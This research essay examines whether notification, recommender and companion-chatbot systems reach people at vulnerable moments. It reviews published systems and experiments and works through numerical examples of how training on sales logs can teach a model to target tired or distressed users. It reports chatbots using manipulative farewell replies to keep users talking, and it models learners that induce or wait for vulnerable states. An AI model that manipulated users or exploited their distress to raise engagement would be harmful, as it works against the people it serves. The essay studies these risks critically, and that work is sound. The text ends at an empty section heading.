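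The result suggests that losing money affects choices separately from having little of it. This matters for a platform that can infer bad financial news, because a person who has just lost income may find a quick loan more attractive even if they could manage without it. But income loss is only one kind of distress, and the result doesn't show that sadness or anxiety caused the impatience.

Mood affects some professional decisions even when the decision-maker has no money at stake. Meier and colleagues cite research in which judges ruled more harshly after their college football team lost, after terrorist attacks and in hotter weather. The football result is the most useful because a lost game changes neither the case nor the judge's income. However, it doesn't show how mood affects shopping, since a bad mood that makes a judge harsher could make a shopper either spend more or stop shopping.

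The effects of sleep loss need separate evidence from those of tiredness at work. Andersson and colleagues compared nurses at nearly the same time of day, partly so that differences in sleepiness wouldn't distort the result, so their finding can't be extended to a person who has been awake since the previous morning. Together, these studies make it plausible that a distressed person will spend or borrow differently, but they don't measure how much or settle the effect of a sleepless night.

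### Do people regret these choices?

The payday evidence that comes closest to showing regret is about people who planned to pay down debt and fell short. Kuchler and Pagel's *Sticking to Your Plan* (2019) studied 516 Americans who had joined an online service for managing debt. Their credit card debt averaged $13,808 when they signed up, and each had set a repayment target. For every dollar they planned to repay, they reduced their debt by 25 to 30 cents.

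Kuchler and Pagel used the payday spike to study why people fall behind on their plans to pay off debt. They measured how much each person's spending on items such as restaurant meals rose when a paycheck arrived, after filtering out the effect of credit limits. A bigger rise indicated more short-run impatience. They then separated people who seemed aware of their impatience from those who didn't, on the theory that aware people act more patiently when they have more resources. Among the aware group, those with bigger payday rises paid off less debt. A habit of going out for dinner every second Friday could also produce a payday rise, but it wouldn't explain why people with bigger rises fell further behind on their plans.

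Bernheim and Rangel give weight to commitments that people make in advance. These repayment plans are similar, though not binding, so they give some reason to think that people did not endorse part of their payday spending. But someone can miss a target without regretting a particular dinner, and people who seek help with debt are an unusual group. Olafsson and Pagel think that uneven spending probably does little harm in the wider population. A payday offer is therefore most likely to be exploitative when it reaches someone who is trying to get out of debt.

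The evidence on fatigue includes no comparable measure of what shoppers think later. Pittman recommends waiting until morning to avoid buyer's remorse, but the experiments measured reactions to ads before anyone had bought anything. The parole research does measure the consequences of decisions, but for the prisoners rather than the judges. Meier and colleagues estimate that raising a prisoner's chance of parole by one percentage point lowered the chance of a return to prison by 0.6 points. If that estimate is right, some of the refusals late in a session were probably mistakes, whether or not fatigue caused them.

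Payday has by far the best evidence of a change in spending, from tens of thousands of people in three countries, and the only evidence here that links the change to people's own plans. Fatigue comes second, with good evidence that a brief mental load changes reactions to ads but conflicting evidence about longer tiredness. Distress has the weakest evidence, both on whether choices change and on whether people stand by them later. The income experiment shows a change in patience under controlled conditions, but it doesn't test whether participants stood by their choices once the shock had passed. A returned order would be a more direct sign of regret than a missed repayment target, although many people keep things they wish they hadn't bought.

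## Do deployed systems reach people at those moments?

Companies have published a good deal about how their systems time notifications, and live tests show that this timing changes what people do. But they have published very little about the condition of the people who receive them, and it is mostly unknown whether the notifications arrive when people are tired or distressed. Independent researchers have audited companion chatbots and run experiments on how they respond when someone says goodbye. The most serious allegation, which Facebook denies, is that it told advertisers when teenagers felt worthless.

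### LinkedIn's queue

LinkedIn sends many messages that would be just as relevant a day later, such as a reminder of a colleague's work anniversary. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company chose when to send them. Each user had a queue of waiting messages. Every few hours, a program either sent the top message or put it back. When a message was about to expire, a separate rule sent or dropped it.

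The older version of the program estimated how likely the person was to visit LinkedIn within a set period, with the message and without it. It sent the message if the relative rise passed a threshold, τ:

(P(visit if sent) − P(visit if not sent)) / P(visit if not sent) > τ

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.2. At breakfast a man has a 50% chance of opening LinkedIn anyway, and a message would raise this to 55%. That is a relative rise of 0.1, so the program sends nothing. At 10 p.m. his chance is 5%, and a message would raise it to 7%. That is a relative rise of 0.4, so the program sends the message, although it adds only two percentage points and would have added five at breakfast. Yuan and colleagues divide by the baseline to allow for differences in how active people are, but within one person's day this also favors hours when he is less likely to open LinkedIn anyway. He may be tired then,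 or just busy.

The engineers had to set τ by hand. At zero, the program would send any message that helped at all, which Yuan and colleagues expected to annoy people and reduce visits in the long run. A higher threshold holds messages back for a better moment, but the rule does not estimate whether one is coming. Finding a good value typically took one to three weeks of live testing.

LinkedIn replaced the rule with a reinforcement learner called a double deep Q-network. Its reward is a site visit. For each choice, sending or holding, a neural network estimates

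Q = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is 1 if the person visits before the next decision and 0 otherwise, r₁ is the same for the following period, and so on. A discount γ below 1 makes later visits count for less. The program takes the choice with the higher Q. If sending at 2 p.m. is worth 3.1 future visits and holding is worth 3.3, it holds the message, because the estimate for holding includes visits that a later message could bring. Nobody has to specify what makes the later moment better.

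To train the network, the team collected a week of data from a small share of users. The older rule made most of the decisions that week, with random ones mixed in so that the log would also cover choices the rule wouldn't have made. The inputs that Yuan and colleagues name are:

- the user's locale and the size of their network
- the number of unseen notifications on the app's badge, messages in the queue and messages sent in the past 24 hours
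- the time of the user's last visit and the number of visits in the past week

None of these features measures the user's condition. Some could be proxies for it, since a last visit at 3 a.m. suggests little sleep, but Yuan and colleagues did not test for this. The stakes are also low, because a badly timed notification about a work anniversary usually takes up only a minute or two.

LinkedIn has since extended the approach. Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a second system for time-sensitive messages, such as an alert about a live video. It rewards clicks and visits and penalizes the number of messages. Ocejo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers*, replaced that kind of learner with a model that takes in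 a short sequence of past situations, decisions and results. Engineers give it a target, such as a return near the 70th percentile of what similar situations have produced, and it predicts the action that goes with that result. It can send a push notification, update the app's badge or do nothing.

The 2025 model uses more than ten times as many input features as its predecessor. Ocejo and colleagues describe only some of them, which are similar to the older inputs but give more detail about the content of each message. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the full set reveals about a person's state, though a larger set gives a model more chances to find a proxy for it.

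### Kuaishou and Douyin

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has published a more direct model of timing. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *TIM*, divide the day into equal slots and predict how likely each user is to click a notification in each one. The inputs include the notifications the person received and clicked in the same slots on previous days, how long they were active and how many videos they watched. The model also distinguishes work days from rest days. Another algorithm sets a daily quota for each user, and the system spreads it as follows:

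notifications in a slot = daily quota × click rate in that slot ÷ sum of click rates over all slots

Yang and colleagues derive the number of notifications to send in each time slot by maximizing expected clicks minus a penalty for crowding many notifications into one slot. For one particular size of penalty, the best allocation is exactly proportional to the click rates. For example, if a user has a quota of six notifications and the day has three slots with click rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, she gets one in the first slot, two in the second and three in the third.

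A person who clicks most at 1 a.m. will therefore get most of their notifications around then, whether they are unwinding after a late shift or lying awake wishing they could put the phone down.

In a live test, Yang and colleagues compared this personal timetable with evenly spaced notifications and with a single timetable based on everyone's average click rates. The personal timetable raised the click rate by 1.2% relative to even spacing, and the shared one by 0.4%. The same algorithm set every group's quotas, and the personal timetable did not clearly change the number of notifications sent. This is good evidence that timing notifications to the individual brings more clicks, though the effect is small. Watch time rose by 0.07%, which could easily be chance.

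Douyin, ByteDance's video app, now has a system that also decides when to consider sending its next notification, using a planning model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, say the system is fully deployed on an app with more than a billion users. At the chosen time, a small filter removes unpromising cases, and an execution model decides whether to send anything. The system receives a reward when the person becomes active that day and a penalty if they turn notifications off. Its inputs include user features, the current time and the time of the previous notification.

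Zhang and colleagues also compared the execution model's decisions at different hours. Among heavy users who had not yet opened the app that day, the increase in the share of messages it approved was largest in the evening. Among light users, the change had turned negative by then. Their explanation is that a heavy user who is still away at night can probably be brought back, while a light user probably can't.

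This result comes closest to exploitative timing among the published results on notifications. A heavy user who has stayed away until 9 p.m. may have been at work all day, or may have been trying to take a day off from the app. In the second case, the system sends its message when they have almost succeeded. Zhang and colleagues do not separate these groups, and neither does the reward. The two fixed limits they describe block new messages for some minutes after a delivery or a visit, regardless of the time of day.

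The live tests of these systems measured return visits and signs of annoyance:

| System | Compared with | Change in activity | Sign of annoyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, 2022 | Threshold rule | Sessions +0.30% | Notification unfollows −4.37% |
| LinkedIn, 2025 | Earlier reinforcement learner | Sessions +0.72% | Notifications sent −1.68%, opt-outs not reported |
| Kuaishou, 2024 | Even spacing | Daily active users +0.10% | No clear change in people switching notifications off |
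| Douyin, 2026 | Schedule planned in advance | Active days per user +0.28% | People withdrawing permission −1.91% |

Both LinkedIn systems sent fewer notifications than the ones they replaced, and Douyin's cut the share of notifications that arrived within 20 minutes of the previous one by 36%. These results do not suggest that companies simply bombard people. When fewer people turn notifications off, the notifications are probably irritating people less. But someone can spend an hour watching short videos at night, regret it the next morning and still leave notifications on. None of the tests included a question about whether people were glad to have come back.

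Some engineers recognize part of this problem. *HGenPush* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Kuaishou system that chooses which video or author to recommend in a notification. The engineers note that clicks mainly reflect initial interest, not satisfaction, and add a training stage with rewards based on other user feedback. That may improve what the system recommends, but the system doesn't decide when to send the notification.

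The logs from each system also help train the next. Ocejo and colleagues trained their model on a week of its predecessor's decisions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Facebook engineers first trained a notification policy entirely on the old system's logs, then retrained it daily on data it had produced itself.

### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. The language model GPT-4o simulated the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot before the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and kept the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, which two of the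 researchers classified by hand.

They judged 59% of the replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The average for these five apps is 37.4%. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, and including it would lower the average to 31.2%.

The replies classed as manipulative varied widely. About a third suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say without anyone minding. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer if left alone, and 13% described physically restraining the user, such as by grabbing their arm. De Freitas and colleagues found explicit farewells in only 12% to 23% of conversations in three other datasets, though they were more common in long conversations.

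To test whether such replies work, they had 1,161 US adults talk to a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a farewell from a short menu and received one of six replies at random. One was a neutral goodbye, and the other five used tactics from the audit. Participants could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

After the neutral goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. The most effective tactic was a hook, in which the AI said it wanted to say one more thing before the person left. People who saw it sent an average of 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. De Freitas and colleagues describe this as up to 14 times more messages, but the baseline was very small, and the hook added only 82 seconds. The other tactics averaged between 0.93 and 1.59 messages, still more than the neutral goodbye.

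The hook kept people talking by making them curious, while some of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% of people replied politely, some reassuring the chatbot as they left. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

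In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read and rated one of the replies. Needy and coercive replies made them more inclined to give up the app, but the hook did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tracked only messages and cancellations would therefore see the hook as a success.

These experiments show that what a chatbot says when people try to leave can delay them. They are weaker evidence of exploitative timing as defined earlier. Wanting to leave is not in itself a vulnerable state, even if some people say goodbye because they are exhausted. In the first experiment, the researchers decided when participants should say goodbye, so the delay didn't interrupt the participants' own plans. Nobody in that experiment was asked the next day whether they minded the delay.

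The cause of the apps' behavior is also unknown. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether it comes from optimizing the models, from developers' instructions or from a side effect of fine-tuning. The audit recorded only the replies, and in the experiments the researchers supplied the replies. Flourish shows that companion chatbots don't have to behave this way, but the apps differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause. On Character.ai, for example, users create many of the characters, so some clinginess may come from them. Training on user reactions can change how a chatbot says goodbye. Meta's assistant learned to sign off with love this way, but it didn't try to keep people from leaving.

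### Facebook and unhappy teenagers

In 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document about the moods of young users. The document covered 6.4 million high schoolers, students and young adults in Australia and New Zealand, according to Consumerist's *Facebook Reportedly Let Advertisers Target Teens Who Feel “Worthless”* (2017). TechSpot's *Facebook denies targeting people based on their emotional state* adds that marketers working for major Australian banks saw the document. Its analysis tracked moods over the week, and teenagers were supposedly "building confidence" in the first days and wanting to "broadcast achievements" at the weekend.

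Mumbrella's *Facebook rejects claims it targets ‘insecure’ teens* reported that Facebook admitted the document existed but disputed its purpose. In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), Facebook said that it offered no tools to target people by emotional state, that the data was anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had ever used the analysis to target ads. It also conceded that the research had not gone through the normal review process.

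Aggregated data would still allow crude timing. An advertiser who knows that teenagers tend to feel worse on a certain day can buy ads for that day without identifying anybody. No such campaign is publicly known.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's director of global public policy until 2017, made a much stronger claim under oath to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 (testimony reproduced in Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). She said that Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless, helpless or like a failure, and passed this on to advertisers as a good time to reach them. She also said that if a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, the company treated that as a signal to show her a beauty product. This would be an almost pure case of exploitative timing if the girl bought the product because she felt bad and later wished she hadn't.

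*Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (Wynn-Williams, 2025), her written answers after the hearing, says that Meta inferred emotional states from posts, photos, comments, private conversations and information from data brokers. She called the practice widespread throughout her years there. The documents she cites are less specific. One is marketing research from 2016 on how brands could "tap into emotions", and another is a patent application for inferring personality traits such as emotional stability. Traits last longer than moods, and a patent application doesn't show that the company built the system. Neither document shows that Facebook detected when a particular teenager was feeling low and sold an ad on that basis.

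Internal messages give the allegation some support. Grassley (2025), then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, quoted them in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg. While employees were discussing how to respond to the 2017 article, the policy executive Joel Kaplan asked whether they were really unable to confirm that Facebook didn't target people by insecurity or by how they felt. Rob Sherman, the deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." Grassley argues that this exchange makes the public denial appear misleading.

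The exchange shows that a senior privacy official could not rule the practice out, but it doesn't show that the practice happened. He may have been unable to rule it out because an ad delivery system trained on clicks could learn to target unhappy teenagers without anyone offering advertisers a tool for it. Facebook's denial that it had such tools would then be true but would not rule out the practice. This is speculation, and the messages don't show what Sherman had in mind.

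Meta dismissed Wynn-Williams's memoir, which contains the same allegation, as a mix of old claims and false accusations. According to Grassley, the company has kept pointing to its 2017 statement. The document and its circulation to marketers are well established, but the claim that advertisers reached individual teenagers at their worst moments rests mainly on Wynn-Williams's account.

### Betting and loan offers

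Bad timing could do the most harm in gambling and lending, where the public evidence on timing is weakest. No bookmaker or lender appears to have published anything like the LinkedIn or Kuaishou papers, and no outside audit seems to have compared the times of their messages with customers' losses, cravings or paydays. A 2025 English judgment against Sky Betting concerned a gambler's consent to marketing, not when messages arrived. It is unclear whether the bank marketers who saw Facebook's document worked on loans.

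The methods would transfer easily to gambling and banking. A bookmaker could keep LinkedIn's queue and use deposits instead of site visits as the reward. A bank can already see when its customers' wages arrive. Someone in these industries has probably tried something similar, but this is only a guess. Testing it properly would require the time of each message alongside deposits, losses and pay dates, and the companies hold those records.

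## How does training on the logs teach a model to exploit timing?

A model can learn exploitative timing from an ordinary sales log, even if every record is accurate. In an invented example, the shopping app now has two offers for the same headphones. Offer A is a plain discount that lasts all week. Offer B has a countdown clock and a warning that the price will never be this low again. Customers are vulnerable during 20% of the hours when the app could message them, and calm the rest of the time.

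| Per 1,000 messages | Sales | Endorsed later | Regretted later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer A, any hour | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Offer B, vulnerable hours | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Offer B, calm hours | 20 | 18 | 2 |

The pressure in offer B works on tired people and puts rested people off.

### Two biases in one log

The app's old system sent 60% of B's messages in vulnerable hours, three times their share of the day. For every 1,000 messages with offer B, the log therefore shows

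0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 sales

compared with 40 for A. A model that ignores the hour will choose B. But if the app then sends B evenly through the day, it will make only

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36 sales

and would have done better with A. This is sampling bias. It costs the company money, so the company has a reason to look for it, and a live test of B against A would reveal it.

A model that can tell which hours are vulnerable avoids this mistake. It estimates B's sales as 100 in vulnerable hours and 20 in calm ones, regardless of how the old system divided the messages. All its predictions are correct, and when it then sends B in vulnerable hours and A in calm ones, sales rise to 52 per 1,000 messages.

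The remaining problem is label bias. *Net endorsed sales* counts each endorsed purchase as +1 and each regretted one as −1. On this measure, offer B scores 20 − 80 = −60 in vulnerable hours and 18 − 2 = +16 in calm ones, while A scores +32 at any hour. A is always better for the customers, but a policy trained on sales still sends B whenever they are vulnerable. Counting regretted purchases as zero instead of −1 wouldn't change the ranking, since A would score 36 at any hour, while B would score 20 in vulnerable hours and 18 in calm ones.

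In this example, more accurate prediction removes the sampling bias but not the label bias. Compared with sending A all day, the model that accounts for the hour raises sales from 40 to 52 but lowers net endorsed sales from 32 to 13.6.

Experiments in other fields confirm that models can reproduce biased labels. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) describes models trained on admissions scores that the researchers had deliberately biased by gender or race. Models that read the applications as embeddings, long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, repeated the bias, while models that used a readable list of rubric items did not. The rubric's protection was limited when the researchers favored features that only correlate with being male. The hour of a purchase is similar because it only correlates with tiredness.

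### Does bias in the data always produce bias in the model?

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that biased training data doesn't always produce a biased model. Its example is police officers who search pedestrians for contraband and, because of bias, search African Americans on weaker suspicion. The data show whether a pedestrian was carrying contraband only if an officer searched them. Officers also act on things they don't record, such as a pedestrian's nervousness.

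A model trained on these searches rates African Americans as *less* risky the more biased the officers are, because officers who search nearly everyone in a group find contraband in a smaller share of their searches. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and they also found it in a simulation they built from New York City's stop-and-frisk records. But the model inherits the bias if engineers train it to predict whom the officers searched, or if they assume everyone the officers didn't search was carrying nothing.

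Message logs show how someone responds to an offer only if the app sent one. If the old system used unrecorded information to message only the most likely buyers at night, the logs will make night look like a better time to sell than it is. If it messaged everybody at night, the recorded sales rate will be lower and closer to the truth. So a model won't learn to favor night just because many messages were sent then.

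Training on the logs can teach a model to exploit timing if engineers count every hour without a message as an hour without a sale. Suppose the logs cover 10,000 hours, 2,000 of them vulnerable and the rest calm, in which the app sent 1,000 messages with offer B. The 600 messages in vulnerable hours led to 60 sales and the 400 in calm hours led to 8, so the sales rate per message was five times as high in vulnerable hours. If engineers instead divide sales by all hours, including those without a message, the rates are 3% for vulnerable hours and 0.1% for calm ones, which makes vulnerable hours look thirty times as good for selling B.

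Rambachan and Roth assume that the outcome is recorded correctly, which in their example rules out officers who plant evidence. The equivalent assumption for the app is that a sale means the customer is better off. Their more reassuring result therefore applies to sampling bias but not to label bias.

### Inferring the state

The model has to infer from proxy features whether a customer is vulnerable, but even weak evidence can change the offer. If the probability that a customer is vulnerable is p, offer B makes 20 + 80p sales per 1,000 messages and offer A makes 40, so B sells better whenever p is above 0.25. Customers are vulnerable 20% of the time, so a clue that raises p from 0.20 to 0.26 switches the offer from A to B.

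These weak guesses hurt the customers much more than they help the company. At p = 0.3, switching from A to B gains 4 sales per 1,000 messages, but net endorsed sales fall from +32 to −6.8.

Real proxies for tiredness can be this weak. In *Patterns of smartphone typing performance by time awake*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared typing speed with hours awake for 366 first-year doctors in the United States. They used 45,042 typing sessions from the doctors' iPhones and sleep times from their watches. After adjustment for the time of day and other factors, the doctors typed fastest about 7.5 hours after waking, at 0.098 standard deviations above their own average. By 15.3 hours after waking, they were more than 0.1 standard deviations below it.

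Suppose the app's customers type 0.2 standard deviations slower when they are vulnerable. Typing speed alone would then push the estimate past 25% only when someone typed about 1.5 standard deviations or more below their usual speed, which would happen in roughly 7% of sessions. A model could combine typing speed with other clues, but the time of day is probably a better one. In the doctors' data, the correlation between hours awake and closeness to midnight was 0.67. Nearly every log records the time, which has many legitimate uses.

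Some researchers label states directly. The recommender in *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025) sorts daily records into clusters and labels each cluster with an emotion by rule of thumb. A day with a lot of scrolling and little watching counts as "stressed", though a bored person might produce the same record.

Distress is harder to detect than this suggests. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* cites earlier studies that linked three hours or less of sensor data to momentary stress, tiredness and self-control. But those studies used heart rate and skin conductance, which a shopping app doesn't normally have. According to *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, some studies report more than 90% accuracy in detecting anxiety from phone data. But the median study in recent reviews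 had only about 60 participants, and only 2% of studies tested their models on outside data.

Two larger studies from 2026 compared their models with a very simple rival, which always guesses a person's own average mood:

- Zhu, Yang and Thompson (2026), in *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, followed 133 adults for two weeks. Personal averages explained 40.2% of the variation in negative mood. A model that added phone data and recent moods explained 45.2%.
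- Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect*, studied 242 outpatients with conditions such as depression and anxiety. They used heart rate, steps and location, and their best model barely beat the personal averages.

These models mostly predicted who tends to feel bad, but exploitative timing depends on predicting when someone feels bad. This is a real obstacle to the first step, though a smaller one than it seems, because a sales model never has to predict mood. It learns from purchases, so it can pick up any pattern that comes before them, including patterns nobody would recognize as distress. A large platform also has far more data than either study.

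The step requires a usable proxy. Without one, the estimate stays at 20%, and a model trained on evenly spread messages will choose A all day.

Engineers could try to create this situation by hiding the hour from the model. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) explains that leaving out a feature improves predictions of the true outcome if, once the other features are taken into account, the feature is correlated in opposite directions with the recorded label and the true outcome. Its example is arrests used as a stand-in for crime. Living in a heavily policed neighborhood makes a future arrest more likely. But of two people with the same arrest record, the one from the heavily policed neighborhood has probably committed fewer offenses, since the police there catch a larger share of crimes.

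The hour in the headphones example meets this condition. Moving from calm to vulnerable hours raises B's sales from 20 to 100 and lowers its net endorsed sales from +16 to −60. But hiding the hour from the model brings back the sampling bias. On the app's actual log, a model that can't see the hour finds 68 sales for B and sends it all day. Hiding the hour also achieves little if the model can infer it from other features. Rambachan and Roth make the same point about race, which a model can sometimes reconstruct from the remaining data.

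### Concentrating on the best-paying state

So far the model has chosen only which offer to send. A notification system also chooses when to send it, and this makes the result much worse for customers:

| Policy | Sales per 1,000 messages | Net endorsed sales |
|---|---|---|
| A all day | 40 | +32 |
| B all day | 36 | +0.8 |
| B in vulnerable hours, A in calm hours | 52 | +13.6 |
| Same offers, more messages in hours that sell well | 63 | −3.4 |
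| B only, and only in vulnerable hours | 100 | −60 |

If the app can send each person one message a day, and everyone has a vulnerable hour at some point, the policy in the last row produces the most sales. The old system sent 60% of B's messages in vulnerable hours. Nobody told the new system to look for tired people, but it sends all of its messages in those hours because that option scores highest.

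The fourth row uses Kuaishou's notification rule, which sends notifications in proportion to each time slot's click rate. If sales replace clicks and there are one vulnerable slot and four calm ones, the vulnerable slot gets 100 ÷ (100 + 4 × 40), or 38%, of the messages. Kuaishou's penalty for crowding notifications together makes the outcome far milder than in the last row, but the customers in this example would still be better off with no messages.

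A reward that subtracts refunds can stop this step, but only if people return enough of what they regret buying. If a returned purchase counts as no sale, offer B still outsells A in vulnerable hours unless customers return about 79% of the purchases they regret. If each return also costs the shop as much as a sale earns, the threshold falls to about 39%. Many people never return things they wish they hadn't bought, so a shop could count refunds carefully and still reward showing B in vulnerable hours.

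The step also fails if vulnerable people buy less, as tired people might, because the same optimization would then steer messages away from them.

### A more skewed log each time

The new policy's messages become the next model's training data. Suppose the app decides when to send B based on when B's last sales occurred. In the original log, 60 of B's 68 sales came in vulnerable hours, so 88% of the next batch of messages goes out in those hours. After another round, the share is 97%.

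Starting from a fair log delays this only slightly. If B's messages are evenly spread at first, the share sent in vulnerable hours rises from 20% to 56%, then 86%, then 97%. Each round multiplies the odds that a B message falls in those hours by five, because B sells five times as well then. After one round, the share is already close to the 60% in the app's log.

Engineers can stop this spiral by dividing sales by the number of messages sent, which gives 100 and 20 in every round. Even then, a policy that always sends the bestseller will never send A in vulnerable hours, so its log will have no data on how A would have done there. Sending some messages at random would provide that data, as it did in LinkedIn's case.

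Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated such a loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018). Communities of 100 simulated users chose items based partly on their own preferences and partly on how highly a recommender ranked each item. When the recommender trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike and then recovered. When it retrained on the growing log in each of 90 rounds, every method except random recommendation made choices more alike than was ideal, without a matching gain in what users got from them. The users who gained less than they could have tended to be those whose choices had converged most.

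This supports the idea that repeated training can amplify a recommender's influence on its own data. It is only indirect evidence about timing, because the simulation assumes that an item is always worth the same to a user. Chaney and colleagues acknowledge that in reality this value varies with mood, but they expect the variation to be small, especially for important choices. Their assumption is weakest for choices like an impulse purchase at midnight.

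A field experiment comes closer. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied one of China's largest short-video apps, where 28 celebrities had recorded videos telling people to go to sleep. For a week in 2022, the app boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, stopping for each user once one had appeared. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Use during those hours rose by 14.75% in the campaign week and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the boost ended.

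Luo and colleagues attribute this persistence to the recommender. They think it had been showing some people too few celebrity videos, and that their responses to the campaign taught it to show more entertainment. Over the next eight weeks, games made up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations for users in the campaign than for other users, and books a 2.4% smaller share. Categories popular with celebrity fans tended to gain share. A pure novelty effect would probably have faded when the videos stopped.

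But the direction of cause is less certain than the change itself. The app's video scores depend partly on the time of day, so people who had started staying up later for any reason would also have seen a different mix of videos. The effect is also surprisingly large for one short video.

Luo and colleagues say the campaign revealed demand that the recommender had missed. They may be right, but the extra viewing could also reflect what people find hard to stop watching at 3 a.m. Nobody asked the viewers which it was, and a recommender trained on viewing time would respond the same way in either case.

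The loop requires at least two rounds, and AdLlama's training had only one, so it couldn't produce the loop. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeating the training as a next step.

### Waiting for a vulnerable state or causing one

A learner that adds up rewards over time can also use timing in ways that a one-step learner can't. Suppose the app has one message left for a customer who is calm, and each later hour has a 20% chance of being vulnerable. If it sends offer A now, the chance of a sale is 4%. If it waits an hour, the average chance is

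0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 4% = 5.2%

so it should wait, unless a sale loses more than 23% of its value with each hour of delay. LinkedIn's notification system holds messages back by similar reasoning, although it is waiting for a better chance of a visit.

A learner could also make vulnerable hours more common. For example, a late-night video alert might sell nothing but keep some people awake, raising the chance that they are vulnerable the next day from 20% to 40%. If the app sends B in vulnerable hours and A in calm ones, the next day's sales rise from 52 to 64 per 1,000 messages, while net endorsed sales fall from +13.6 to −4.8. Only a long-horizon learner can attribute those extra sales to the alert.

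In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that long-horizon training gives recommenders a direct incentive to manipulate users. They focus on lasting changes in preference that make people easier to satisfy. Keeping someone awake would give the recommender a similar but more temporary benefit.

A model will learn to act on this incentive only if it tries the alert often enough and connects it with sales a day later. With the numbers above, a simple experiment would need about 6,000 people with the alert and 6,000 without it to detect the rise reliably. A large app has enough users for that, but a model that is changing many things at once may still miss the connection.

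Training a model to maximize only the next sale doesn't always prevent this step. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a test in which a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward now but raises it in the next round, so a program trained to maximize only its immediate reward should defect. Simple learners did, but when the researchers trained several programs in parallel and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best, the programs often learned to cooperate, because the selection process rewarded long-term results. Q-learning, the family of methods that LinkedIn's system belongs to, also led to cooperation in some cases.

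A company can create the same effect by hand if it trains short-sighted models but keeps whichever version had the best monthly sales, because that selects for long-term influence. This step therefore fails only if the selection is short-sighted too, or if the system's messages don't affect people's later states.

### Wording that spreads to other hours

A language model that writes the messages can learn from timing even if it has no control over when they are sent, provided the reward model is given only the text. Suppose offers A and B are two wordings of the same discount. The log records 68 sales for B and 40 for A, so the training data labels B as the better wording. The language model then learns to write countdowns and warnings for everybody, including rested people, who are put off by them.

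The result is "B all day" in the table, with 36 sales and net endorsed sales of +0.8. Most of these messages don't exploit anyone's timing, because most recipients are calm. But they are worse messages, and a fifth still reach people in vulnerable hours. They also sell less than A would, so a live test should catch an error this large. AdLlama's live test found more clicks, which suggests its training data were not this badly skewed, though a smaller distortion is still possible.

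The closest real case is Meta's assistant, which learned to say goodbye more often because people gave hearts at the end of chats. In the training data, messages with the word "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart. Han and colleagues found the word in 0.72% of replies from the ordinary model, 2.0% from a version trained with a small weight on hearts, and 2.8% from one with a larger weight. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the ordinary model. In one conversation, the model answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. In another, it kept answering a user's gibberish with goodbyes.

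So wording that had earned rewards at one moment spread to moments when it made no sense. This happened even though the reward model's input included up to ten turns of the conversation, which gave some indication of whether the chat was ending. The case doesn't involve users in a vulnerable state, and an early goodbye does little harm. It shows that the mechanism works in a commercial chatbot, but not that any chatbot has learned to talk to everyone as if they were exhausted.

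Han and colleagues limited the problem by giving hearts less weight. The resulting model used "bye" more often than the ordinary model, but not in every reply. Comparing texts only with others sent to similar people in the same hours would address the cause more directly. Giving the hour to both the reward model and the writing model would also stop the wording from spreading, but a system trained on sales would then use its countdowns only on people who are too tired to resist them.

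## Have trained models been seen to exploit vulnerable users?

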